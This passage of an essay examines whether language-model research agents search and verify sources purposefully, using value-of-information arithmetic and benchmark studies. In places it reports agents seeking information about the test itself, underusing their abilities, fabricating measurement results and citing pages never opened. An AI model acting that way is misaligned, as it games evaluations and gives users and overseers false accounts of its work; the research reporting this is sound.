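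Purpose also shows in what a searcher ignores. In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, Friedman (2020) imagines spending an hour outside Grand Central Station counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. She could learn a great deal about her surroundings in that time, but she has to ignore nearly all of it to get the count right. She draws on the principle that someone who wants to figure out a question ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out. By the same principle, an agent looking for the height of a lighthouse has good reason not to open a page about its keepers, however reliable that page is. Opening many pages is therefore not in itself a sign of purpose.

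### Actions that improve the evidence

Cognitive scientists call an action epistemic if someone takes it to know better what to do next. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, contrast epistemic actions, which uncover information that is hidden or hard to work out in the head, with pragmatic actions, which bring someone physically closer to a goal. They studied players of Tetris, a video game in which the player turns and shifts shapes as they fall, one at a time, to fill rows at the bottom of the screen.

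If players turned a shape only to fit it into its final place, one with four orientations would need 0, 1, 2 or 3 turns with equal probability, or 1.5 on average. The players turned shapes more than that. Kirsh and Maglio's explanation is that turning a shape on the screen is faster than imagining it turned. A player can turn it on the screen in as little as 100 milliseconds, whereas a pilot test with three players suggested that turning it mentally takes 800 to 1,200. On this account, the extra turns are useful even though they don't directly advance the game.

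*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models. It proposes a design but reports no experiment of its own. Under the proposal, an agent would judge whether its evidence is ready for the decision before it answers. If the evidence isn't ready, the agent can do three things. It can acquire missing evidence by searching or by asking the user what a question means. It can transform evidence whose form hides what matters, for example by breaking a total into its parts. It can also probe, which means creating a situation that produces evidence no existing source contains. In one simulated laboratory, an agent can find out whether an unknown material conducts electricity by building a circuit with it.

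The agent might need any of these to answer the lighthouse question. It acquires evidence when it opens the authority's page. If it has found the height of the light above the sea and the height of the cliff, it can transform them into a rough height for the tower by subtracting the second from the first. If a directory lists a "height" and it is unclear which height that is, the agent could run a small probe by comparing the directory's entry for another lighthouse with the two heights it already knows for that one.

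Another query is not always the right response to a gap. An agent that has found two heights and needs the difference can subtract them, although it may look diligent if it keeps searching for a page that states the answer. A tool call alone doesn't show that a search is purposeful, since "[p]urpose is not visible in an action's surface form", as Liu and colleagues put it. They want traces to record the pending decision, the evidence before and after each action, and the change in the evidence that the agent expected. Such a record would help, but a model can write down a plausible expectation that had no influence on its query, so evaluators would still need to check whether the agent acted differently when the expectation failed.

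### When another search is worth its cost

Decision theorists can put a number on looking before deciding. The value of information is the expected value of choosing after seeing a result, minus the expected value of choosing now:

VOI = Σ_k P(e_k) · max_a EU(a | e_k) − max_a EU(a).

Here e_k is a possible result of the search and P(e_k) is its probability. EU(a) is the expected utility of giving answer *a*, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. EU(a | e_k) is the expected utility of *a* after result e_k. A search is worthwhile if VOI is greater than the utility lost by searching. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) credits Janina Hosiasson with first publishing the idea, in 1931. Frank Ramsey had the idea too, in unpublished notes, and philosophers of science usually cite I. J. Good's 1967 version.

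Suppose that an agent gives a probability of 0.7 to a tower of 24 metres and 0.3 to one of 41 metres. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so the expected utility of an answer is just the probability that it is right. The agent can consult one report, at a cost of 0.05, that is right 90% of the time whichever height is the true one. There are four possibilities:

| | Tower is 24 m | Tower is 41 m |
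| --- | --- | --- |
| Report gives 24 m | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |
| Report gives 41 m | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |

Without the report, the agent's best answer is 24 metres, which is right with probability 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.70. With the report, it can pick the answer with the larger number in each row, which gives an expected accuracy of 0.63 + 0.27 = 0.90. The gain of 0.20 exceeds the 0.05 penalty for getting the report, so the search is worthwhile.

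If the agent instead starts at 0.95 for 24 metres, the top row becomes 0.855 and 0.005, and the bottom row 0.095 and 0.045. The larger number is now in the 24-metre column in both rows, so the agent should answer 24 metres whatever the report gives. Its expected accuracy is 0.855 + 0.095 = 0.95, the same as before. The report can't change the answer, so its value is zero and giving up 0.05 for it would be a waste. An agent that followed the report anyway would lower its accuracy to 0.90.

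The table also contains the proof that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, a general result that Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. An agent that chooses after the report takes the larger entry in each row and adds these up, while an agent that chooses now adds up each column and takes the larger total. The first result can never be less than the second. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* reports the standard view that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. For a research agent, the costs include time and money, and Liu and colleagues add risks to privacy and safety.

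The same arithmetic shows why the decision to stop should depend on what the agent has found. Suppose the agent that started at 0.7 could buy a second, independent report that is equally reliable and has the same price. If the first report gave 24 metres, the probability of that height is 0.63 / 0.66, or about 0.95. Another report couldn't change the answer, so the agent should stop, and a rule such as "always read two pages" would be wrong here. If the first report gave 41 metres, the probability of that height is 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79. Another report would raise expected accuracy to 0.90, a gain of about 0.11 for a price of 0.05, so the agent should look again.

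Looking only one search ahead can make an agent stop too soon. If the agent is 0.95 confident in its answer, a single report has no value, but two independent reports of 41 metres would make that height the likelier one. Consulting both would raise the agent's expected accuracy to 0.981, which is still an improvement after deducting 0.01 for each report. Giving a single report zero value also assumes that only the answer matters. Pettigrew describes Graham Oddie's version of the theory, which values accurate degrees of belief for their own sake. The single report moves the agent's confidence from 0.95 to about 0.99 or 0.68, and a user who asked how sure the agent was would want to know that.

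An observer can also misjudge what a search is worth to the agent. Kirsh and Maglio compare Tetris players with a shopper looking for a cheap camera, who should stop when the expected saving from one more shop equals the cost of going there. An observer can work out that stopping point without knowing how the shopper thinks, but the value of rotating a Tetris shape depends on what the player is computing at that moment. Likewise, an agent that reopens a page may learn nothing that a person would count as new, but still use the text better the second time.

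The third mark requires only that a model search longer when it is unsure and when the available sources are good, and stop sooner when searching takes more resources. None of the marks requires the model to calculate expected utilities.

### Hard cases

If a chatbot's software searches the web for every message, including "What is two plus two?" and "Thanks, that's all," the searches are retrieval on cue because no gap in the model's knowledge triggers them. Developers who don't trust a model to detect such gaps can reasonably decide that it should always search, but then they, rather than the model, have weighed the benefits of searching against the drawbacks. If the model then sends further queries in response to the first results, those queries may be purposeful even though the first one was not.

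A system with a memorised search routine is harder to recognise. Suppose it sends three queries for every lighthouse, adding "height", then "official", then "tower metres", and then answers. It may well start from a real gap in its knowledge, and its traces will look thorough. But it would send the same second and third queries even if the first page had settled the question, or if all the results had been about a different lighthouse. It therefore fails on dependence and on stopping. Adding a branch, such as "if the page has no number, try the local council", would make its queries depend on the results only for the one difficulty that somebody foresaw.

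A system may adjust its queries to what it finds and stop searching sensibly, yet always take its final answer from its parameters. By the formula, the information is then worth nothing to the answer, because every result leads to the same act. Skyrms points out that the theorem assumes decision makers will update on what they learn and then choose the best option. His counterexample is a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst option. The search can still be purposeful, just as a person can research hotels carefully and then book the usual one. But if the answer never responds to the results, we should suspect that the search has some other purpose, such as supplying links to accompany the answer.

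One unchanged answer isn't enough to show this, since the agent that started at 0.95 was right to keep its answer after a contrary report. A better test is to give the system evidence strong enough that it should change its answer.

People don't always meet the standard either. Someone who googles the weather and does it again two minutes later has no gap to fill the second time. But a habitual search can still be purposeful. A woman who looks up the forecast every morning without thinking about it doesn't yet know that day's forecast. If she tries another site when the first is down, and skips the search when she has just heard the forecast on the radio, her habit has all three marks.

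### Can a learned routine be purposeful?

A sceptic may object that a language model only follows learned routines when it searches. On this view, training has disposed the model to produce certain queries after certain text, and any behaviour triggered this way is retrieval on cue, however elaborate it is.

Kirsh and Maglio's Tetris players are a good counterexample, because some of their epistemic actions were learned routines too. Before about 1% of drops, a player slid the shape away from its intended column to the nearest wall and then back, which let the player count the squares to the correct column. Players used this check more when dropping from higher up, where it was more useful because the column is easier to misjudge. A routine that ran regardless of need would not show this pattern. Intermediate players dropped shapes from an average of about 13 squares up, but from about 19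 when they had checked first. For experts, the averages were about 16 and 20.

Searchers also don't have to know why they search. When a shape first appears at the top of the screen, it is partly hidden. Sometimes players can identify it by the column it appears in, and sometimes only by turning it. The players were more likely to turn the shapes that they couldn't have identified by column. Yet in interviews, none of them reported noticing that shapes start in different columns.

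The sceptic can reply that height on the screen is itself a cue, so the wall check is only a better-chosen trigger. That is partly right, but every purposeful search has some cause, and a search can respond to a cue and still begin from a gap in knowledge if the cue is the gap itself or something that reliably goes with it. How closely the cue follows the gap therefore matters more than whether there is a cue. Suppose a model has learned to search whenever a question mentions a current price. In most conversations, this works as well as recognising what it lacks. But the model would search needlessly when the user has already pasted in the shop's live price list, and would not search when asked about an obscure, unchanging fact it doesn't know. A model that did the opposite in both cases would have learned something about what it lacks, not only about topics.

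How an agent acquired its search behaviour doesn't settle whether it searches purposefully or retrieves on cue. Butlin even makes a history of learning from consequences a condition of acting for a goal. The Tetris players show only that a routine can be sensitive to missing information, and each of their tricks dealt with one narrow kind of uncertainty. Experiments are needed to show whether a particular agent's searching is sensitive in this way. Liu and colleagues suggest one that bears directly on the objection, in which researchers tell an agent which action to take, then make the same action available without saying when to use it. An agent that does well only when told can carry out the action but can't recognise when it needs to.

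## Whether current agents search purposefully

Current agents can pursue an obscure answer through many searches, and they often change their queries when the results are poor. They are less reliable at noticing missing information that nobody has pointed out, and at judging when they have enough. The evidence comes mostly from final scores, which give the share of questions an agent gets right, whether by searching, remembering or guessing, and from traces, which show how it went about them. A trace alone can't show that an agent searched purposefully, so some researchers also changed the agents' circumstances.

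### Persistence on hard questions

BrowseComp, a set of test questions from 2025, is the usual measure of whether agents can find facts that are hard to locate. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that BrowseComp's writers worked backwards from the answer. To write such a question about the Carrow Point lighthouse, someone might pick facts that each fit many lighthouses but together fit only one, such as a keeper who published hymns, a disused quarry next door and a jetty that a ship once rammed. The answer is quick to check once found, but the question gives an agent no obvious phrase to search for.

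Deng and colleagues report that scores on BrowseComp rose from about 10% to 70% in 15 months. Scores have kept rising since. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* page, which collects published scores, lists two models from earlier in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.3%. In October 2026, the page ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first at 92.2% and GPT-6 Astra second, although OpenAI, which makes both, describes Astra as state of the art on browsing.

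These scores measure a model together with its search setup. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 88.5% when several copies worked as a team. For single agents, Steel.dev gives Claude Opus 5 90.8% and Sol 90.4%, which reverses their order. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, ran its own tests with four search providers and limits of 1, 5 and 25 search rounds. Its best result was 89.0%, for Claude Opus 5 with 25 rounds, with a margin of error from 86.2% to 91.3%. The leading models' scores differ by less than that range, so their exact ranking means little.

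A high score also doesn't prove that an agent found the answer by searching for it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that BrowseComp's answers leak onto the public web through papers and blog posts, where an agent can come across them. Agents have also sought information about the test itself.

Memory is probably a bigger problem. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes experiments on eleven models by a team from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company Xiaohongshu. Without a search tool, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions from memory, and Kimi K2.6 answered 25.5%. The researchers then let the models search an index from which they had removed every page that supported the answer. MiniMax M2.5's score fell to 8.0% and Kimi K2.6's to 2.3%.

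So part of a BrowseComp score reflects what a model remembers. The fall from 44.5% is harder to interpret. The Decoder takes it to mean that searching leads agents to abandon correct hunches, but an agent that half-remembers an answer and finds no support for it has some reason to doubt it. The agent's answers also depended on what its searches returned, since an agent that ignored the results would have kept its score. Some of the fall could also come from runs that ended without an answer.

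To limit the role of memory, the same team wrote LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact from the 90 days before the question was written. The team took these facts from sources such as earthquake catalogues and film databases, and avoided famous events. According to The Decoder, performance dropped sharply when models could not rely on memory alone.

### Noticing what is missing

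In the Carrow Point run, the agent seemed to notice that a page gave the wrong kind of height. Sometimes, however, the question itself lacks information that only the user can supply. Deng and colleagues built InteractComp to test whether agents notice this. Each of its 210 questions has an obscure answer but describes only the features that answer shares with something similar and better known. A user might ask about a white lighthouse with a fog signal on a northern headland, meaning Carrow Point, when a famous lighthouse fits just as well. Searching can't show which one the user means. The agent can search, answer, or ask a simulated user a question, to which the user replies only "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

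GPT-5 did best of 17 models, answering 13.73% of the questions correctly. When the researchers supplied the missing details at the start, it answered 67.88% correctly, so it could usually answer once it knew what the question meant. The first figure is low partly because the question writers revised any question that at least two of three trial models could answer without asking.

The more informative result is that the models rarely asked questions. When the researchers raised the limit from 5 rounds to 20 on a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5 went from 1.14 questions per task to only 1.90. Forcing it to ask eight questions before answering raised its accuracy from 20% to 40%, so it was able to get useful information by asking but mostly didn't.

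Asking more often isn't enough, however. GPT-4o-mini asked something in 74% of its rounds and still got only 7% right, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained little when the researchers forced it to ask. Deng and colleagues attributed 70.5% of GPT-5's failures to answering after hardly any questions. GPT-5 seldom detected that it was missing information. They attributed 87.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures to fixing on the wrong candidate despite searching and asking, because it had trouble finding the question that would supply the missing information.

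Newer models still have this weakness. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* reports on DiscoBench, which a team from Tencent and Tsinghua University built from 211 mostly Chinese tasks with 463 ambiguous points. The team tested eleven models from 2026. Without a hint that something might be ambiguous, the best model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, completed 43.1% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 39.8%, and Qwen3.6 Max completed 12.3%.

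The page in front of an agent can also be misleading, even when the question is clear. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) presents 750 tasks in which the visible page often points to the wrong decision. For example, a refund request may look fraudulent until the agent opens the customer's order history. The tasks concern online shops, Reddit moderation and Wikipedia edits. Each task lists the pages that a proper investigation requires, and the investigation score is the share of those pages that the agent visited. The researchers ran eight models on a sample of 115 tasks.

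On the Wikipedia tasks, the models scored between 29% and 33%. Sakib and colleagues attribute most of that score to the page that loads automatically at the start, which can count as one of the required pages. The agents rarely opened the other articles. On the shop and Reddit tasks, where scores ranged from 27% to 62%, the agents went beyond the first page but often missed the decisive evidence on the pages they reached.

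The researchers then added hints, such as telling the agent to check a user's actual comments. The investigation score rose by 3.2 percentage points on Wikipedia, 16.0 on the shop tasks and 9.0 on Reddit. This resembles the comparison that Liu and colleagues proposed between telling an agent which action to take and leaving it to recognise the need. The agents could evidently reach some of the relevant pages but hadn't gone there unprompted. The true gains may be smaller, because the researchers used the results from whichever of two kinds of hint worked better for each model and type of task.

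Visiting more pages didn't always lead to better decisions. With hints, decisions improved by 11.4 points on the shop tasks and 7.9 on Reddit, but did not improve on average on Wikipedia. Agents could also decide well after investigating badly. On Reddit, Qwen-3 235B scored 76.7% for its decisions but 30.3% for the reasons it gave, so the decision score alone would have greatly overstated how well it investigated.

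### Responding to what a search returns

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, looked at how agents respond to individual search results. For their benchmark, SeekBench, three annotators labelled 190 traces containing over 1,800 steps. They marked each search result as clear (C = 1) or unclear (C = 0), and as sufficient to answer the query (Q = 1) or insufficient (Q = 0). The evidence state is the sum,

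E = C + Q,

so 0 means poor evidence, 1 partial and 2 good. A directory that lists two heights for Carrow Point without explaining them might contain everything the agent needs and still be unclear, which would make its state 1.

The annotators agreed well with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). GPT-4.1-mini agreed with them almost as well, at 0.73, so the researchers used it to label 28,493 more traces. These came from six agents built on the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One was the base model with no training for search, one had worked examples in its prompt, and four had learned to search through reinforcement learning.

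After a poor result, agents found good evidence soonest when they refined the query or followed it up with a related one. Repeating the same query helped very little. ASearcher, the trained agent with the best answers, also recovered best from poor results. This is some evidence that basing queries on earlier results helps, though it may be that when a question is easy, good follow-ups are easier to think of and the evidence is quicker to find anyway.

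The six agents ranked differently by final score than by their traces. Shao and colleagues scored answers by F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. ASearcher scored 39.8 and the base model 33.5, with the other trained agents in between. But the base model and the version with worked examples were best at fitting their reasoning to the evidence. The researchers called a reasoning step grounded if the retrieved text supported every factual premise in it. For these two agents, the grounded share rose from 0.49 with partial evidence to 0.64 with good evidence. For ASearcher it rose only from 0.50 to 0.55, and for Search-R1, another trained agent, from about 0.10 to 0.14.

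The labelling rule may account for some of this difference. It counts a step with a plan but no factual claim as ungrounded, even if the plan is right. "This page gives only the height of the light, so I need the tower's" could pass, while "I need the tower's height" would fail. An agent that had learned to write terse plans would therefore score poorly even if it searched well.

Another of their experiments avoids the problem by having one agent write an answer from the evidence another had collected, without searching again. Search-R1 scored 3.5 points higher with the base model's evidence than the base model did with the same evidence, so the base model had found more than it managed to use.

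Larger models also make poor use of what they find. According to The Decoder, the Harbin and Xiaohongshu team found that over half of their agents' queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything retrieved, and that this share rose to between 70% and 80% as the search went on. When the agents found relevant evidence, they used it less than a third of the time. Ignoring that evidence is harder to defend than basing queries on the model's own reasoning, which can be a good way to test a hypothesis. For example, someone who suspects that Carrow Point is the answer might search for its hymn-writing keeper.

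Agents may not open the right page. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Ganguly (2026) put the decisive page at the top of the search results for two open models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, and they often left it unopened. When the models received the decisive passage directly in their input, accuracy was 51.0 percentage points higher than in a neutral condition for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron. Much of the failure therefore occurred before the models could reason about the evidence.

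A model's earlier mistakes can also lower its accuracy. Ganguly inserted the models' own wrong answers into the conversation. When the inserted answer was confident, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points, even though its input contained passages with the right answer.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, found a related pattern in six research agents, five of them commercial. The agents relied heavily on what they retrieved early in a run and used much less of what came later, even when the later material was more relevant to the question. Zhan and colleagues call this an anchor effect, but it could also be sensible, since an agent that has settled the question with early sources doesn't need later ones, however relevant. The study's relevance scores can't distinguish anchoring from this sensible behavior.

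### Stopping too early and too late

Shao and colleagues also measured whether their agents answered at the right time. An agent stops too early if it answers without reaching good evidence, and is too cautious if it reaches good evidence but doesn't answer.

| Agent | Answer score (F1) | Answered without good evidence | Had good evidence, gave no answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 33.5 | 63.1% | 3.0% |
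| With worked examples | 36.0 | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| DeepResearcher (trained) | 36.0 | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| ReSearch (trained) | 38.3 | 40.6% | 4.7% |
| Search-R1 (trained) | 39.3 | 22.6% | 18.7% |
| ASearcher (trained) | 39.8 | 34.3% | 4.4% |

On this measure, the trained agents did better. Waiting for evidence also helped, since their answers were right 31.6% of the time when they had good evidence and 8.4% when they had none. The agents probably could not rely on memory for many of their early answers, because the researchers had removed questions they could get right without searching. The base model wrote reasoning that fitted its evidence but still answered too readily. Search-R1 had the opposite problem and failed to answer in almost a fifth of its runs even though it had the evidence it needed. Reward design may explain some of these differences.

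GPT-5 also stopped too early in InteractComp, where it asked few questions and answered with most of its rounds left. Later experiments show that a false document can also make an agent end its search too soon.

Agents in these studies also search for too long, though less often. In one example from Shao and colleagues, the ReSearch agent had to find out who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. It retrieved a passage naming the comedian Jack Dee as the winner, but then wrote that it still had to find the winner, ran unnecessary searches, and finally answered "Jack Dee". The run still counts as a success in the final score. The problem was more serious in Ganguly's experiments, where Nemotron used up its search budget and gave no answer in 19 of 51 runs, even though the decisive passage was already in its input.

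Long searches can also make an answer worse. In the DiscoBench tests, repeated searching often did worse than guessing. If an agent settles on the wrong film or athlete early on, its later queries can all be well formed and still be about the wrong one.

When a question has no answer, an agent should stop and tell the user. Zhan and colleagues made 25 unanswerable questions by changing a detail, such as a date, in answerable ones. They ran each question twice and counted it as correct if either run was correct. Google's Gemini agent never recognised that a question was unanswerable. An open-source agent from Salesforce did so for 80% of them, but it also answered none of the 25 answerable questions, so its score reflects a tendency to give up rather than an ability to tell when it should. OpenAI's agent got 28% of each group right, so it was at least not giving the same response to everything.

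### Ability that goes unused

GPT-5 did better when researchers forced it to ask questions, and web agents investigated more when hints told them where to look. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned this kind of gap into a measure. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has for the goal in its prompt. A weak model that does its best therefore counts as fully goal-directed, and a strong one that coasts does not. In simplified notation,

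GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_full − R_random),

where R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_full is what the model would achieve if it used its abilities fully. Suppose that a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. The possible towers are 14, 16 and 18 cm high, so picking at random gives 16 on average. If the model could average 17.8 but actually averages 17.2, its goal-directedness is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67.

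The information-gathering task is a version of this in which the model doesn't know the blocks' heights. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The instructions say that repeated measurements help. With one reading each, a model would put a 10 cm block and a 9 cm block in the wrong order about 23% of the time. Averaging ten readings of each would reduce that to about 1%.

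To estimate R_full, the researchers first asked each model only to measure a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully during the larger task. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in March and April 2025.

Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. This can be reasonable, since measuring a block again adds little useful information when it is plainly too short. But most of the models also built worse towers than their measuring ability allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities and, given the margin of error, may not have fallen short at all.

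In one trace, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements of each, and carried on without doing so. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they stayed well below what it could have built.

The traces show that the models nearly always understood how measuring served the larger task, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the shortfall. A separate check ruled out the loss of accuracy that long inputs can cause. A competing goal is harder to rule out. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, so a model that measures each block once may be putting those aims ahead of the tower. Its behaviour would then be goal-directed, but only partly towards the goal in the prompt.

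These models are old, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before acting, because they often made up the results of their own measurements. The exact figures probably don't apply to current systems. The general finding has held up better. Sakib and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and on average the models still investigated more with hints than without them.

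### Errors over a whole run

An agent can respond to gaps and stop at a sensible point but still lose track of the question. Zhan and colleagues audited complete runs to see where this happens. They split each run into single claims and actions, then compared the claims with the documents the agent had retrieved. They chose their 100 tasks to provoke errors: two other agents had done worst on 75 of them, and the other 25 were unanswerable. Error rates in ordinary use should therefore be lower than those in the audit.

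Between 10% and 15% of the claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved. For another 7% to 21%, the cited document didn't support the claim, but something else the agent had retrieved did. The agents also dropped some of the user's requirements (4% for OpenAI's agent and 28% for Salesforce's). If a user wants a full-time job in a particular city and the agent drops "full-time", each query may still follow from the last, but the search no longer serves the user's request. The agents plainly misread the request much less often, in under 4% of actions.

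Zhan and colleagues argue that early errors lead to later ones, but their evidence is mixed. In the runs of the Gemini and OpenAI agents, over 57% of the errors that later errors seemed to depend on occurred in the first third. But fewer than 2% of the planned actions relied on an earlier false claim. They also link claims using an automatic test of whether one implies another, and one claim can imply another without having caused it.

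The agents' accounts of their own searches contain errors too. Sakib and colleagues compared what their web agents wrote with the pages they had visited, and found made-up facts in 12.6% of 2,424 runs. Some agents gave figures that appeared on none of those pages, and others cited pages they had never opened. A moderator who read only the explanation would have believed that the agent had looked at the cited pages before deciding. The comparison relied on software that picks out names, numbers and links, so it may have missed subtler inventions and flagged some harmless rewording.

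## How checking a source differs from happening on a reliable one

A research agent can search purposefully for a lighthouse's height and still accept a misprint. To catch the misprint, it has to verify the figure, which means testing it against other evidence and changing what it accepts if the test fails. Incidental access is easy to mistake for verification. An agent has incidental access when it gets reliable information because of how other people or systems have arranged its environment, without testing anything itself. For example, if a search engine ranks the lighthouse authority's page first and the agent copies the height from it, the agent gets the correct height without verifying it.

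### Four conditions

Suppose that an agent looking for the height of the Carrow Point tower opens the hobbyist's page, which gives 42 metres instead of 24. The agent verifies the figure if it meets four conditions:

1. It singles out a claim or a source to test, in this case the 42 metres.
2. It tests the claim against evidence that doesn't merely repeat it, such as the authority's list of lights, which comes from the authority's own survey.
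3. A bad result would change what it accepts. The list gives 24 metres, so the agent drops the 42 or at least reports the conflict.
4. It runs the test because the claim might be false. Hobbyists sometimes copy numbers wrongly, and the agent would have had less reason to look further if it had started from the authority's page.

Behaviour that fails one of these conditions can still look like checking. For example, an agent might open five pages about Carrow Point for background, including the list of lights, and write its answer from all of them. Both heights are then in its input, but it hasn't singled out either one as a claim to test or compared it with anything. It might print 24 only because the page giving that height came last.

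An agent might also look for confirmation of the 42 metres and find two more pages that give the same height, both copied from the hobbyist. If the tower is either 24 or 42 metres tall, both heights are equally likely at the start, and a page with its own measurement is right 90% of the time, then one such page giving 42 makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of 42. Three independent pages would make them 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If two of the three are copies, the odds stay at 9 to 1, or 90%. Even a 50% chance that the second page copied the first greatly weakens the support it adds. The second page would then give 42 with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if that height is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if it is false, so its agreement multiplies the odds by only 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.7, instead of 9.

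The third condition fails if the agent opens the list, reads 24 metres and still prints 42, with a link to the list. It also fails if the agent has already settled on its answer and opens the list only to have an official source to cite. This second failure may not be visible in a single trace, because a real check of a correct figure also leaves the answer unchanged. An experimenter would have to change the number in the list and see whether the answer changes.

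The fourth condition is that the agent's checks depend on the risk of error, so that it checks a hobbyist's figure more readily than an official one. Suppose the user also wants to know when the light first shone. The agent opens the list to find the date, notices the 24 metres next to it and corrects its answer. It deserves some credit for noticing the conflict, but it found the evidence by accident and would have reported 42 without the question about the date. The condition doesn't require the agent to feel doubt, just as acting for a goal doesn't require consciousness. If a programmer hard-codes a comparison with a second page, the product as a whole verifies its sources, even though the model inside it may not.

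An agent can test either a claim or its source. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) makes this distinction for people, who can be on guard about whom to believe or what to believe. A reliable informant must be competent, meaning they have genuine information, and benevolent, meaning they intend to share it. Both can vary with the occasion. In the paper's example, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints in general, but less trustworthy about a print she is selling. Similarly, a tourist board may know a lighthouse's opening hours well but its height poorly. A firm selling flats in the tower may know the height but have a reason to exaggerate it. The agent could test the claim itself by looking at a photograph. If the tower is about twelve times as tall as its two-metre door, it is about 24 metres tall, so a claimed height of 42 metres can't be right.

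### Good sources and good checks

The agent's behaviour and the quality of its source can vary separately:

| | The page is right | The page is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The agent checks** | It opens the authority's page, compares the 24 metres with the builder's plans, finds that they agree and answers 24. | It opens the hobbyist's page, compares the 42 metres with the list of lights, drops the figure and answers 24. |
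| **The agent doesn't check** | It opens the authority's page because that page ranks first, and answers 24. | It opens the hobbyist's page because that page ranks first, and answers 42. |

Three of the four agents give the right answer. The two in the bottom row behave identically, and one is right and the other wrong only because of the search ranking. Grading only the answers would group the lucky agent with the two that checked. To tell whether an agent verifies its sources, an evaluator has to compare the rows by finding out what the agent would have done with a different page.

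The table shows only checks that work. The list of lights could contain a misprint too, and then an agent could check carefully and still be wrong.

In *The evolution of testimony*, Michaelian draws up a similar set of combinations for people, based on whether they watch for deception and whether others often deceive them. He points out that when people watch for deception and usually avoid it, the main reason may be something else, such as the honesty of most speakers. The agent in the top left cell is in this position. It deserves credit for checking, but it would have given the same answer without the check.

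### Why ordinary accuracy barely separates them

Consider two invented systems that each receive the top search result for a question. The repeater accepts whatever the result claims. The checker tests the claim first, catches 80% of falsehoods and wrongly rejects 2% of truths. Count a decision as correct if the system accepts a true claim or rejects a false one. If a share *p* of the top results are true, the expected scores are

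repeater: p

checker: 0.98p + 0.80(1 − p).

When 95% of the top results are true, the repeater scores 95% and the checker scores 93.1% + 4.0% = 97.1%. On a 100-question test, they differ by about two questions, which chance could easily hide. When only 40% of the results are true, the repeater scores 40% and the checker scores 39.2% + 48.0% = 87.2%, so the same two systems differ by about 47 questions.

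The checker outscores the repeater by 0.80 − 0.82p, where p is the share of results that are true. This lead reaches zero when about 97.6% of the results are true. Above that point, checking lowers the score because the checker rejects more true results than false ones. If 99% of the results are true, the checker scores 97.8% and the repeater scores 99%.

Many tests make the checker look even worse because they count only right answers. If the checker gives no answer after rejecting a claim, it answers correctly 93.1% of the time in the friendly environment, compared with 95% for the repeater. In the hostile environment, the figures are 39.2% and 40%. But the checker gives the user fewer wrong answers, 1% instead of 5% in the friendly environment and 12% instead of 60% in the hostile one. A test that scores a wrong answer the same as an admission of failure would show none of this benefit,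 unless the checker went on to find the right answer elsewhere.

An evaluator needs to see the same system in both the friendly and the hostile environment to identify a checker. A system that rejected every claim would score 60% in the hostile environment, well above the repeater, without testing anything, but it would score only 5% in the friendly one. This is why planted-source experiments compare an agent's behaviour with and without the false document. The example assumes that the checker catches 80% of falsehoods in both environments, but accidental misprints may be easier to catch than documents written to deceive.

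### Barns, archers and luck

Philosophers speak of epistemic luck when someone is right only through a kind of luck that seems to fall short of knowledge. Goldman (1976) gives a famous case in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*. Henry is driving through the countryside and correctly identifies a barn. He doesn't know that the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to be looking at a real barn, but he would have called a façade a barn too. Most people would grant that Henry knows it is a barn until they hear about the façades.

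Henry's evidence is the same with or without the façades, so it can't explain why people change their minds about whether he knows. Goldman argues that to know something, a person must be able to tell it apart from the relevant alternatives. In his similar case about identical twins, Sam sees Judy in the street and takes her for Judy. If he would also have taken her twin Trudy for Judy, he doesn't know that it is Judy. We can likewise ask whether the agent that copied 24 metres from the authority's page would have copied 42 just as readily if the hobbyist's page had ranked first.

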